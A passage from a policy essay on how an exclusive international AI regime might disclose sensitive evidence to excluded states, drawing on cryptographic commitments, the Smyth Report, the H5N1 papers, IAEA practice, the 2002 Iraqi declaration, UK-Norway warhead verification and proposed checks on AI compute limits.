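The group of recipients grew, but partly because powerful institutions asked. Most countries have no seat on the Financial Stability Board, and their bank supervisors may be the last to hear. If the members plan to inform allies in the first month and everyone else in the sixth, they should publish that schedule at the start, so that later recipients don't need someone influential to ask for them.

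### Sealing a document and opening it later

A member that promises to publish its reasons in a year can revise them before then. Cryptographic commitment makes such changes detectable. It uses a hash function, a public procedure that turns any document into a short string of characters called a hash. The same document always gives the same hash, and there is no known practical way to recover a document from its hash or to find a second document with the same hash.

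The member writes its document *m*, picks a long random number *r*, and publishes only

*c* = H(*r*, *m*)

where H is the hash function. On the opening date it publishes *r* and *m*. Anyone can then put them through the same function and compare the result with *c*. If the member has changed so much as a comma, the two will differ.

The random number is essential when the secret is short. Suppose the member publishes a hash of its yes-or-no answer to whether any training run exceeded the limit in 2026. An outsider can hash "yes" and "no" and see which one matches. A figure between 0 and 10,000 is hardly safer, since a laptop can try every possibility in less than a second. If the hash also includes a random number 256 binary digits long, the outsider would have to try up to 2^256 numbers for each possible answer, which no computer could do.

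Anthropic has used hashes in this way for flaws that Mythos Preview found. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026), published on 7 April 2026, includes 15 hashes of reports and attack programs that Anthropic could not yet release because over 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. The documents concern web browsers, the Linux operating system, a phone's lock screen and cryptography software, among other things. Anthropic promised to replace each hash with the document behind it within 135 days of reporting the flaw.

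Anthropic now keeps a public ledger, which held 7,349 hashes on 2 November. It discloses each entry in stages. At first, an entry shows only the hash and a date. Anthropic adds the severity of the flaw once it has told the software's maintainers, then the name of the project and the type of flaw when the disclosure period ends.

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* lists what goes into each hash, and the list does not include a random number. This matters little for a full report, because a snooper would have to guess every word of the technical description. But if a hash committed to only a yes or no without a random number, a snooper could find the answer by hashing both and seeing which matched.

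A commitment proves that a text has not changed, not that it was true. Carlini and colleagues point out that the files behind their hashes could be empty. A government that committed to a false statement in June could reveal it in December, and the hash would still match. It could also commit to two contradictory documents and reveal only the one that later suited it. The members should therefore publish a single commitment for each question, label it with the question, and accept that outsiders will hold any unrevealed commitment against them.

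The commitment date in Anthropic's ledger comes from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day Anthropic computed the hash. So an outsider who wants proof of timing has to keep a dated copy of the ledger.

Even with these limits, a sealed document could have been useful in June, when foreign governments heard several competing explanations for the American access order. If the Commerce Department had published a hash of its internal reasons on the day of the order and released the document later, those governments could have seen which explanation officials had written down at the time. Officials could still have left their real motive out of the memo, but they could not have substituted a better-sounding explanation after seeing how the public reacted.

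### The Smyth Report

The Smyth Report of August 1945 was a staged disclosure with written rules for what it could include. Henry DeWolf Smyth, a physicist who had worked on the bomb project, began writing it in 1944, so the text was nearly ready when the first bomb fell. To be included, a fact had to help readers understand the project or be useful to American scientists. It also had to seem harmless. A fact met this requirement if a group of 15 scientists, no more than five of them senior, could discover it in a good college laboratory within a year, since it would soon come out anyway.

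That test is an estimate of how long a secret will last, much like the open-weight lag. The officials also used the report to set limits on what could be disclosed. Scientists could discuss its contents, but the foreword warned that anyone who disclosed more without permission faced severe penalties under the Espionage Act.

The report left out implosion, the technique of squeezing plutonium that made the Nagasaki bomb work. But it described the main ways of producing bomb material and confirmed that several of them had succeeded. Early in 1946, a Soviet publisher printed about 30,000 copies in Russian, which gave an overall picture to engineers who were not allowed to see the spies' reports. Historians don't know how much time this saved, because they cannot separate its effect from that of the spies' information. Leaving out implosion did not keep it secret from the Soviet Union, the Americans'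 strongest rival, because Klaus Fuchs had already told Moscow about it.

The US government could not take back what it had released in the Smyth Report, its 1945 account of the atomic bomb project. Princeton University Press's edition that autumn dropped a sentence from the first version about by-products that can shut down a reactor. By later accounts, the Soviet translators compared the two versions, restored the sentence, and learned from its deletion that it was important.

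Old information also stayed useful to weaker states for decades. In 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been enriching uranium with electromagnetic separators, a Manhattan Project method that the United States had abandoned and largely declassified. The Smyth Report had described the method in outline, and later publications supplied much of the detail. An AI regime that delays disclosure until it expects China to have caught up may likewise release something that a small group could not have worked out for another ten years.

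### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They sent their results to the journals *Science* and *Nature*. In December, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. The government was to find a way to give those details to scientists and health officials who needed them. Both journals said their cooperation depended on such a system.

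Nobody managed to build such a system in time. Somebody would have had to hold the full papers, decide who needed them, and stop the recipients from passing them on. Export controls and freedom of information laws made this harder. In February 2012, experts at a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva concluded that the plan was not practical and preferred publishing both papers in full after a delay.

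Countries where the virus was circulating had a particularly good claim to the details. The Rotterdam team had started from an Indonesian strain, and health officials could use a list of dangerous mutations when testing infected birds. Under the redaction plan, Indonesia would have had to apply for findings about a virus from its own territory.

The board reversed its advice at the end of March, after seeing revised versions of both papers. It backed Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The revisions made it clearer that Fouchier's ferrets had not died after catching the virus through the air, and the board now gave more weight to how the details would help surveillance. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

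The delay of about six months was useful because it gave the researchers time to clear up a misunderstanding about how lethal the virus was, and the US government time to issue new rules for overseeing such research. The redaction achieved much less, since every reader eventually got the full text, and the dispute had made the papers famous. The board had recommended the first stage without knowing whether the second was possible. An AI regime that promises a full evaluation report to "states with a legitimate need" would repeat this mistake unless it had already decided which states qualify, who judges their applications and how soon they will get an answer.

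### When the explanation comes too late

Excluded states can object that delayed disclosure always gives them the reasons for a decision once they can no longer change it. The Smyth Report, for example, explained a bombing that no reader could prevent. The American access order of June 2026 lasted 18 days, so under a 90-day rule, foreign governments would have read the reasons for it on 10 September, 72 days after it ended.

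The objection is weaker for restrictions that last. If a restriction runs for six months and then needs renewal, the members can promise to publish the evidence for it after five months. Excluded states would then have a month to use that evidence to argue against renewal. The length of the delay should therefore depend on both when the next decision is due and how quickly the secret becomes less sensitive.

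A fixed disclosure date may also influence the original decision. An official who knows that foreign experts will read a memo in a year has a reason to check its claims before signing it. That reason is weaker if the official expects to leave office before then, as ministers often do. A sealed commitment helps a little, because it prevents a successor from rewriting the memo or denying that it existed.

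Some losses can't be reversed by the time the members disclose their evidence. A country that lost access to a model might sign a ten-year contract with another supplier, and seeing the evidence a year later would not release it from that contract. Compensation might help, but only if the members had already agreed to pay it if their evidence proved weak.

Delay is therefore acceptable for technical evidence, but not for the rule itself or for an urgent warning. However, a government that must decide this month whether to spend a large part of its budget on replacing its power grid's control systems cannot wait for the evidence. If the members will not show that government the evidence now, somebody else would have to examine it on the government's behalf.

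## Can an intermediary examine the secrets for excluded states?

An international body could read the members' evidence on behalf of the government with the ageing power grid. Its experts would study the test reports, perhaps run their own tests, and tell the government only that the danger is real and that it should replace the control systems this year. This is intermediated disclosure, in which a trusted body sees the sensitive material and passes on its conclusion.

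Showing the secrets to five examiners instead of 190 governments reduces the chance of a leak from about 98% to about 10%, at the 2% risk per recipient assumed earlier. But excluded states then have to trust the examiners, who may depend on the members for their salaries, access and evidence.

### Why a promise of secrecy can bring in more information

*Secrets in Global Governance* (Carnegie and Carson 2020) argues that international organisations sometimes learn more when they promise to keep what they learn secret. A government may have evidence that a rival has broken a rule, or that its own conduct has complied with it. Publishing the evidence would help its case, but could also let others change their behaviour in ways that harm that government. For example, when Germany released drone photographs from the former Yugoslavia, Serbian leaders learned that someone was watching the mass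 graves and were able to go back and scatter the evidence.

The government could publish its conclusion without the details. But Carnegie and Carson argue that investigators can do little with a bare conclusion, and that others will suspect the government of manipulating them because it usually has a stake in the outcome. It could instead show the details only to its friends, but they rarely need convincing. For example, the United States might trust Britain and Australia with raw intelligence about a nuclear programme but need the votes of Ghana and Estonia.

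The government could also give the material to an organisation that can keep secrets. The organisation's experts would check the material against other evidence and publish their findings without the sensitive details. To do this well, the organisation needs secure storage and a reputation for impartial technical judgment.

Let *B* be what the government gains by convincing others, *A* the harm if everyone sees the details, and *ℓ* the chance that the organisation leaks them. If the organisation's word is as convincing as full publication, a government that would publish only if *B* > *A* will tell the organisation if

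*B* > *ℓA*

If *B* is 10, *A* is 60 and *ℓ* is 10%, publishing would do far more harm than good, but telling the organisation would do an expected harm of only 6. The organisation therefore doesn't have to be leakproof. One official told Carnegie and Carson that members expected a few states known for cyber espionage to get into some of his organisation's systems, which still kept everyone else out. This would be less reassuring in AI, because the states best at stealing secrets are often also best able to use a training method.

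### Evidence from nuclear intelligence

Until the early 1990s, the IAEA mainly checked what states declared about their own nuclear activities. After inspectors discovered Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991, the agency began accepting intelligence from governments about other governments and improved its protection of that intelligence. Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, collected new data on these disclosures and analysed every known case of nuclear proliferation. They found that stronger protection led states to share more intelligence, and that there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities.

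The finding about sharing is more convincing than the one about suspected facilities. Carnegie and Carson compare the periods before and after the reforms, but much else changed in the 1990s. The Cold War ended, which they say made the reforms politically possible, and in 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access in the states that accept it. Either change could have reduced the number of suspected facilities. The documents in the replication data come from the IAEA, the CIA, the US National Archives and two research collections in Washington, so they probably cover American decisions better than Russian or Chinese ones.

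Other organisations offer some evidence that states will share secrets with an intermediary that can protect them. The United States long withheld intelligence from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, but shared it after the tribunal adopted better protections. That intelligence helped prosecutors indict Slobodan Milošević. By Carnegie and Carson's count, almost half of international organisations have some procedure for handling sensitive information.

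Governments can still choose what to share, and Carnegie and Carson warn that this gives them power over whom the organisation investigates. The United States gives the IAEA more intelligence than any other country. According to *Briefly Noted* (2021), a review of their book, this has led the agency to scrutinise Iran more than Pakistan, an American ally. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because Pakistan never joined the NPT and the agency is allowed to inspect only certain sites there.

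The right to demand records matters even more in an exclusive AI regime, because the members would be supplying evidence about themselves. In Carnegie and Carson's theory, a government with evidence against itself or a friend faces no dilemma and keeps quiet. Members would therefore give a secure intermediary plenty of evidence that a restricted model is dangerous, but very little that a member had exceeded its own training limit. To detect such a violation, the intermediary would need to demand records that nobody had offered.

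### Files, reports and conclusions at the IAEA

The IAEA divides its information into three levels of access. It keeps inspectors' data about particular plants confidential, because its agreements with states oblige it to protect commercial and industrial secrets. Member governments receive restricted reports, including an annual review of how safeguards worked in each country. The public gets a short annual statement of conclusions.

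The wording of the public statement shows how much the agency could check. For some states that have accepted the Additional Protocol, the agency concludes that *all* nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For most others, it concludes only that the *declared* material did. An AI intermediary could similarly distinguish between "no training run exceeded the limit" and "no declared training run exceeded the limit". An excluded state would then learn whether anyone had looked for hidden runs, without learning the methods used to look for them.

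The restricted layer is not very secure. In May 2020, the Arms Control Law blog post *2019 IAEA Safeguards Implementation Report* (2020) announced that a friend had supplied the latest annual review. In 2012, somebody leaked a graph to the Associated Press that supposedly came from Iranian research on nuclear weapons, and outside physicists soon found an error in it. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2012) warned that the IAEA would seriously damage its credibility if it did not vet and handle such material carefully. An AI intermediary should assume that a restricted report sent to a hundred governments will become public.

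Secret evidence is also a problem for the accused state, which may not be allowed to see it. In *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure* (Gevorgyan 2026), the former IAEA official Tariq Rauf explains that a government may tell the agency that another country is buying nuclear equipment on the black market, but forbid it to show that country the information. The reporting government often wants to stay anonymous too. Rauf says the agency cannot independently verify intelligence, so it can ask questions based on a tip but needs further evidence to go further. In *International Verification and Intelligence*, Acton (2014) accepts that sharing intelligence is risky for both sides but considers it critical to verifying arms control.

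An excluded state could easily be accused in this way. If the members told an AI intermediary that Indonesian companies were diverting chips, Indonesia could not answer the charge without knowing which companies. The intermediary should at least collect its own evidence before repeating the accusation, and tell Indonesia enough to reply.

### The Iraqi declaration of December 2002

In November 2002, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to fully disclose its nuclear, chemical, biological and missile programmes. Iraq handed over nearly 12,000 pages on 7 December. The day before, the Council's 15 members had unanimously agreed that the IAEA and UNMOVIC, the UN inspectorate for the non-nuclear programmes, would screen the text before any government saw it, according to UN News' *To prevent proliferation, UN experts to review Iraqi Declaration before sharing it*. Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC,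 said that no government wanted to see anything the others could not, and that the inspectors would report their criteria for withholding passages.

This agreement lasted two days. Screening would have taken seven to ten days, and Preston (2002) reported in the New York Times that US Secretary of State Colin Powell and national security adviser Condoleezza Rice did not want to wait. Powell called officials in Colombia, which held the Council's rotating presidency. He had visited days earlier and announced a large increase in American military aid. A Colombian diplomat acknowledged that going along with Washington was a "political decision".

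Late on 8 December, the presidency announced that members with the expertise to assess proliferation risks would receive the declaration immediately, according to UN News' *Security Council decides to release Iraqi arms declaration to some members*. American diplomats took the first copy, sent it to Washington, and had it copied for Britain, France, Russia and China, the other four permanent members.

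American officials argued that the five permanent members already had nuclear weapons and so had nothing to learn from Iraq's recipes, while the ten elected members had all promised under the NPT not to acquire them. This is a good reason to withhold bomb designs from the ten, but it does not explain why the five could not wait for the inspectors, or why having nuclear weapons qualified a government to read about Iraq's chemical and biological weapons.

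The ten received their edited copies on 17 December, about a week after the five. The common comparison of 12,000 pages with 3,500 overstates the censorship, because the 3,500 pages covered only chemical and biological weapons and missiles. The IAEA handed over another 2,000 pages on the nuclear programme, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, out of an original nuclear dossier of about 2,400. UN News' *Chief UN arms inspector predicts initial analysis of Iraqi declaration* (2002) reports that Blix had described UNMOVIC's edited text as a version of the declaration's "main part", so some of the missing pages may have been supporting documents that the inspectors had not yet edited.

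The IAEA's *Preliminary Analysis of the Nuclear-Related "Currently Accurate, Full and Complete Declaration* gives three grounds for what the agency removed:

- information about weapons technology or the process of making a nuclear weapon
- descriptions of Iraq's attempts to develop that technology, or sensitive equipment for producing bomb material
- anything that would serve as a "shopping list" of sensitive equipment or a guide to where to buy it

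The IAEA called its editing "minimal". Hansard (2002) records the British government telling Parliament that UNMOVIC and the IAEA would decide what to cut, though Blix had also asked the five permanent members for suggestions. Democracy Now! (2002) reported that the United States had made the edited copies itself. That conflicts with the IAEA's account of its own work, so the inspectors probably made the cuts after hearing from the five. The other ten Council members could hardly comment on the cuts because they had not seen the full text.

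### The missing company names

The inspectors also removed the names of foreign companies that had supplied Iraq. Blix announced this beforehand and explained in the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq List Censored to Protect the Innocent and the Helpful* that if the inspectors published the names, no foreign supplier would ever give them information again. His predecessor, Rolf Ekéus, had followed the same policy in the 1990s. Inspectors asked companies what they had sold and to whom, and the answers often exposed front companies buying for Iraq's weapons programmes.

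The newspaper also reports other motives. The inspectors worried about legal liability, since a company might have sold a fermenter believing it was going to a brewery. Council members worried that the list would embarrass their countries' companies.

The inspectors had reasons to black out suppliers' names, since they needed the suppliers' cooperation and a list of willing suppliers could help another country build weapons. But they could also have blacked out a name to spare a company embarrassment, which does nothing to prevent proliferation, and a reader cannot tell which reason applied. The inspectors could have shown each government the entries about its own companies to compare with its export records.

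The names did not stay secret anyway. A diplomat told *Dawn* that the inspectors seemed to have blacked out parts of the text in a hurry, and that the names of some West German and Swiss companies were still legible in the missile section. On the day the ten received their copies, the German newspaper *Die Tageszeitung* published details of German suppliers that it claimed to have found in the declaration, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Germans Were Chief Weapons Supplier to Iraq, Paper Reports* (2002).

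### What the elected members resented

Syria sent its copy back the next day and demanded the full text. In a statement carried by Dawn, it said it would not be a party to the Council's conclusions because it had not seen everything they were based on. Its ambassador attended the Council's meeting on 19 December but did not take part. Norway's foreign minister objected to his country being treated as "second-class", according to MEED's *Ignoring UN protests, US takes control of Iraqi dossier*.

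Syria called it discrimination that five governments had the full text and ten did not, and Norway's complaint was similar. Both countries had joined the unanimous decision to let inspectors withhold dangerous passages from everybody, so the elected members seem to have resented the broken agreement and the exemption for the five much more than the redaction. However, nobody tried the original plan, so we can't be sure it would have satisfied them. Syria was also the only Arab state on the Council and may have welcomed a reason not to endorse a finding against Iraq.

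The editing also delayed the assessment it was meant to support. Blix told the Security Council on 19 December that his analysts had been fully occupied with preparing the edited version, so his comments had to be provisional (*Notes for briefing the Security Council regarding inspections in Iraq*, 2002). Some members had had the text for only one day. He could neither confirm nor disprove Iraq's claim that it had no banned weapons.

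The American ambassador nevertheless said that day that the declaration's omissions were another "material breach" of Iraq's obligations, according to UN News' *Security Council decides to hold further talks on Iraqi arms dossier*. Russia's ambassador also had the full text, but he replied that the Council as a whole should judge it by the inspectors' reports. After the invasion, American investigators found no stockpiles of banned weapons. Blix's caution proved better justified than Washington's confidence, although Washington had read the declaration first and could compare it with its own intelligence.

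### When inspectors work for one government

The UN's previous inspectorate in Iraq, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), had the opposite problem. It worked there from 1991 to 1998, with a staff largely on loan from governments. In the mid-1990s its inspectors began secretly recording Iraqi communications to learn how Iraq was hiding weapons from them. The security services that hid the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, so the recordings could also help someone who wanted to overthrow him.

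In 1998 the United States took over much of the eavesdropping and decided what to pass on to UNSCOM. The Washington Post reported in March 1999 that American intelligence had also hidden listening equipment in UNSCOM's video-monitoring system without the commission's knowledge. These reports supported Iraq's old complaint that the inspectors were spies. Coe and Vaynman attribute Iraq's obstruction to its fear of such spying.

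In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, whose staff worked for the UN instead of their home governments. Blix accepted tips from intelligence agencies but would not give them inspection results in return.

An AI intermediary could fail in either way. Excluded states would fear that its examiners were telling them too little, as in 2002. Members would reasonably fear that an examiner might take their secrets home to a rival state, and the members control access.

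### What an acceptable intermediary would need

The excluded states should help appoint the intermediary's leaders, and neither side should be able to dismiss them without the other's agreement. Blix raised no objection when the plan changed in December 2002 because, he said, the inspectors worked "at the service of the Security Council". The head of a body that answered only to the members of an AI regime would be in the same position whenever the members changed the rules.

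Some of the examiners should come from excluded states. In the earlier example, the members' own label raised a foreign official's estimate that a model was dangerous only from 30% to 35%. Suppose instead that three examiners must all agree before the intermediary confirms the danger. They always recognise a dangerous model, but each would wrongly approve the label for a harmless one half the time. If they judge independently, all three make that mistake one time in eight, and their agreement raises her estimate to

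0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.125) ≈ 77%

If all three examiners work for the members, or see only documents the members selected, their judgments are not independent and their agreement may add almost no evidence. An examiner the excluded states chose is therefore more useful to them than another expert from a member's laboratory.

The members will want to reject candidates they suspect of spying. The IAEA allows a state to reject individual inspectors, but the agency's Board of Governors can review repeated refusals that obstruct inspections. An AI regime could adopt the same rule. It might also reserve a few documents for examiners from member states. When Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme, the IAEA had experts from nuclear-weapon states examine the bomb drawings. An excluded state might accept a similar restriction on the details of a biological weapon if its own examiner could see everything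 else.

The intermediary should give a reason for each passage it removes, so that readers can see how much it cut because of danger and how much to protect a company. American agencies must do something similar when they release documents under the Freedom of Information Act. Someone independent of the members should also be able to read the deleted passages and challenge the cuts. British courts have a similar arrangement, in which a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate sees secret evidence on behalf of a person who is not allowed to see it. Afterwards, the advocate generally cannot discuss the case with that person without permission. An excluded state's reviewer would face the same restriction, so she should ask her country's engineers what equipment they use before she reads the file. Different staff should edit and assess the documents, or the assessment will be late, as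 Blix's was.

Finally, the intermediary must be free to announce that a member refused it access. In 1993 North Korea would not let the IAEA inspect two sites that the agency suspected of holding nuclear waste. The agency reported the refusal, and its Board referred the matter to the Security Council, although neither knew for certain what the sites contained. An AI intermediary could state publicly every quarter whether it had received everything it asked for. If it could only confirm the members' claims or stay silent, members would have a reason to refuse access whenever the evidence was against them.

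### The candidates for AI

Three existing kinds of body could take on part of this work:

| | National AI institutes | UN scientific panel on AI | Evaluators inside companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints them? | Their own governments | The UN General Assembly | The evaluator's organisation, with the company's consent |
| Do people from excluded states take part? | In a few institutes | Yes | Only if the evaluator hires them |
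| Do they see the secrets? | Some do, if the developer agrees | No | Yes, as far as the company allows |
| Who controls redactions? | The institute, its government and the developer | Nobody, as the panel has no secrets to redact | Often the company |
| Can they report a refusal? | If their government lets them | Yes, but they have no right of access | If the contract lets them |

The international network of AI institutes began in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, Britain, Singapore and Kenya. Its strongest institutes have the skill and secure facilities to test dangerous models, as AISI showed with Zero Energy. But each institute answers to its own government, and the network has no power over developers. When the US government asked American companies to stop giving AISI new models before release, the network could not overrule it. A Kenyan institute depends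 on what its partners choose to share, and Thurnherr proposes that those partners withhold the most sensitive results from the network by default.

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 experts serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may come from the same country. The panel is therefore much easier for excluded states to accept than AISI, but its job is to summarise existing research on non-military AI. It has no right to see a restricted model and no system for protecting secrets. By Carnegie and Carson's reasoning, the regime's members will give it nothing sensitive until it has such a system. The United States voted against the panel's appointments in February 2026, so it is unlikely to volunteer any secrets.

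Evaluators who work inside a company can see the most. They may be able to test a model before release, read its internal logs, and ask staff about odd results. But they usually need the company's permission to enter and sometimes to publish. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its report, so readers could take the company's influence into account. Even an evaluator who needed no permission could speak only about the company. If Washington restricted a model for its own reasons, an evaluator inside Anthropic might never learn them.

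The three could be combined. The UN panel could nominate examiners, including some from excluded states, an institute could provide the secure rooms and technical staff, and the members' laws could require developers to admit the examiners. The European Union's AI Act already contains part of such a law. It lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and appoint independent experts to do the work. However, the Act is aimed at models on the European market, so a model that its developer never offered there could escape this power.

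The United States would have to agree to something similar for its own developers, and it could cite the experience of UNSCOM as a respectable reason to refuse. Its objection would be weaker if the examiners could answer an excluded state's question without seeing the secret.

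## Can outsiders check a claim without seeing the secret behind it?

If Britain promised to dismantle some of its nuclear warheads, other countries would want proof. But showing the inside of a warhead to inspectors from Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, would break both countries' obligations under the NPT. In 2007 the two governments began looking for another way to provide that proof. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (Norway and United Kingdom, 2010) describes this as the first attempt by a nuclear-weapon state and a state without such weapons to work together on the problem.

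States outside an AI regime have a similar difficulty because its members will not show them the weights, logs and test files behind their claims.

### Rehearsing with an imaginary bomb

The UK-Norway Initiative developed two methods. One was managed access, an inspection in which the host limits what inspectors see but still lets them answer an agreed question. The other was the information barrier, a device that measures a secret object and shows only whether it passes or fails.

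The information barrier had a gamma-ray detector and an electronic unit that compared the rays' energies with those of the material the host had declared. A green light meant the container held enough of that material, and a red light meant it did not. The unit showed nothing else and deleted its measurements at once. Because a host could rig the device to show a green light, the two countries designed it together. They built it from ordinary commercial parts in separate modules, so that inspectors could ask the host to replace a module and then take the original away to examine.

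Britain and Norway tried both methods in Norway in 2008 and 2009, with their real roles reversed. Norway played "Torland", a nuclear power that had decided to dismantle its last ten "Odin" bombs. Britain played "Luvania", a country without nuclear weapons that Torland had invited to follow one bomb through the process. A cobalt source stood in for the plutonium.

The hosts took away phones and watches, escorted the inspectors, and covered sensitive objects with shrouds. They supplied the equipment and notepads, and read every note before it left the secure area. The inspectors still searched the rooms for hidden radioactive material, had seals put on doors and containers, and checked the bomb's container with the information barrier after each stage of dismantling. To stop the hosts from swapping the seals, the inspectors added glitter in glue, which sets in a pattern nobody can copy, and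 later compared photographs of it.

The inspectors concluded with high confidence that the declared object had gone through the declared process, and the hosts were satisfied that they had revealed nothing sensitive. But the inspectors could not confirm that the object had been an Odin bomb. The green light came on all four times, which showed only that the right kind of material was in the container. A host could put that material in a fake bomb and keep the real one. Norway and the United Kingdom call this the "initialization problem" and had not solved it.

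There were also practical failures. Some seals peeled off painted walls, and the vehicles were almost impossible to seal. At times the inspectors outnumbered the hosts' staff, so some inspectors could take measurements unsupervised.

In December 2010 Britain and Norway ran another exercise, with Norway inspecting a British nuclear weapons site. The planners told the British hosts to put security first and to respond to requests instead of volunteering help. According to the UK-Norway Initiative's *Further Research into Managed Access*, the hosts released no maps and would not explain how the container was built. They allowed four inspectors at a time into the building for at most 75 minutes, and the inspectors spent much of that time changing into protective clothing because the two sides had not agreed on what "the facility" meant. The Norwegians completed their visit but had little confidence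 in what they had learned, and could not even work out how somebody might smuggle material out.

The exercise shows that a host can allow an inspection and still leave the inspectors unable to judge what they saw. A member of an AI regime could do the same by showing visitors a hall full of computers for an hour. The exercise does not measure how much a host's attitude matters, because the planners changed the site and the roles as well as making it deliberately confrontational.

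### A test that never records the secret

An information barrier measures the secret but shows the inspector only a light for pass or fail. The host must be sure that the device contains no hidden transmitter, and the inspector must be sure that nobody has rigged the light. Glaser, Barak and Goldston's *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* argues that such devices complicate inspections and are hard for both sides to approve. Their alternative, published in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), uses an idea from cryptography called a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

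The inspector wants to know whether a test object is identical to a reference warhead. The host fires neutrons at each object, and detectors on the far side count those that get through. The inspector must never see the full set of counts, because it would work like an X-ray picture of the warhead.

For example, a genuine warhead might let through enough neutrons to add 300 counts to one detector, which would register 1,000 with nothing in the way. Before the inspector arrives, the host secretly exposes that detector to neutrons until it holds 700 counts, so a genuine warhead brings the total to 1,000. The host gives each of the other detectors a different starting count, chosen so that a genuine warhead also brings it to 1,000. The inspector then sees 1,000 on every detector and learns only that the object matches.

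Chance variation in the counts could also reveal the secret. A count that averages 1,000 typically varies by about √1,000, or 32. If the host could preload exactly 700 every time, only the last 300 would vary, by about 17, and an inspector could work out the 300 from the smaller spread. The host avoids this by preloading with neutrons too, so that both parts are random and the total varies like any random count averaging 1,000.

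A dishonest host could try to match the preload to a fake. If the fake adds 400 counts, a preload of 600 would also give 1,000. The defence is to make the host bring two preloaded detectors and let the inspector choose at random which one goes behind the reference warhead and which behind the test object. These are the possible totals:

| | Detector with 700 | Detector with 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine reference (adds 300) | 1,000 | 900 |
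| Fake (adds 400) | 1,100 | 1,000 |

If both detectors hold 700, the fake fails, and if both hold 600, the reference fails. The host's best chance is to bring one of each and hope that the inspector uses the 700 detector on the reference and the 600 detector on the fake, which happens half the time. The chance of this happening five rounds in a row is 1 in 32, or about 3%. Glaser (2015) accordingly gives the inspector's confidence as 50% after one round and 95% after five. A total of 900 or 1,100 also reveals something about the objects, so the host can lose some secrecy by cheating or by making an honest mistake in the preload.

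The 2014 results came from calculations. In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) tested the idea on small patterns of aluminium and steel cubes under a black cover. Their detectors held tiny droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them, so there were no electronics for either side to tamper with. The system could confirm a matching pattern without revealing it and pick out patterns that differed significantly. They tested the patterns from only one direction and at one neutron energy, and metal cubes are much simpler than a warhead.

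Other groups have looked for tests that depend more on what an object is made of. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) simulated one that uses slower neutrons, and *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) reported a laboratory demonstration of another.

All of these tests compare one object with another, so the inspector still needs a reference that is certainly real. Philippe and colleagues suggest letting the inspector pick a warhead from a missile on active duty. A government is unlikely to put fake warheads on such missiles in case an inspector chooses one.

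### Six layers for AI

The same ideas could apply to AI, where the secret is a file or a record of what some chips did. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six layers of checks, each of which could in principle catch a violation without the others:

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the AI chips | Chips keep signed records of what they ran | Whoever makes or owns the chips may defeat the features |
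| Network taps | Added devices sample the data that passes between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned networking equipment |
| Power meters and other sensors | Outsiders estimate how much computing the chips did | The estimates are imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | A small, loyal team may stay silent |
| Interviews with staff | Inspectors look for inconsistent answers | People may lie well |
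| National intelligence | Spy agencies look for violations | Other countries can't easily check what an agency claims |

The last three layers need little new technology, but the first three were mostly unbuilt or untested in 2025. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives rough estimates of how long the various methods would take to develop, counting from November 2024. Baker and colleagues found that most of the remaining technical problems were getting little or no attention in early 2025, so the longer estimates are probably the better guide to what was ready in 2026.

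### Did the members stay below a compute limit?

Inspectors could begin by counting chips. Suppose that a member has promised to use less than 60 units of computing power a year, where a unit is again 10^26 operations, and that inspectors count 400,000 H100s. If the chips achieve 40% of their maximum speed all year, they perform

400,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 5 × 10^27 operations

or 50 units. At 50% of maximum speed they would perform 63. The count alone therefore can't settle whether the member kept its promise. Power meters could narrow the range, because busy chips draw more electricity, and a computer that both sides trust could turn the readings into a single answer, "below 60" or "not below 60". Outsiders would learn whether the member had kept its promise without seeing the total, which a close rival might treat as a reason to race.

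The answer keeps the total secret only if the members restrict the questions. Someone who may ask about any limit can halve the range of possible totals with each question, so seven answers are enough to find a total between 0 and 100 to the nearest unit. Norway and the United Kingdom drew a similar lesson from their exercise, and suggest that a host agree to requests only in principle until it has seen them all, because answers that are harmless separately can reveal sensitive information together.

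Both sides have to trust the meters. The members will worry that a meter could also record what the chips are doing, and outsiders will worry that the members have rigged it to read low. But a meter is a simple device that outsiders could supply themselves, and nobody has to trust the AI chips. Scher and Thiergart thought inspectors could be counting chips within a year, so in 2026 counting them mainly required permission to enter. Meters that could withstand tampering by a government were further off, because Baker and colleagues still listed suitable sensors among the things somebody had to design or find.

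### Did the testers have the real model?

For a capability evaluation, an outsider needs to know that the members ran the agreed test, and that they ran it on the model they actually use. Some chips have a feature called Confidential Computing, which seals off a computation so that even the machine's owner can't see inside. A secret test could work like this:

1. The developer and the testers read and approve a program that runs the test and outputs only the score.
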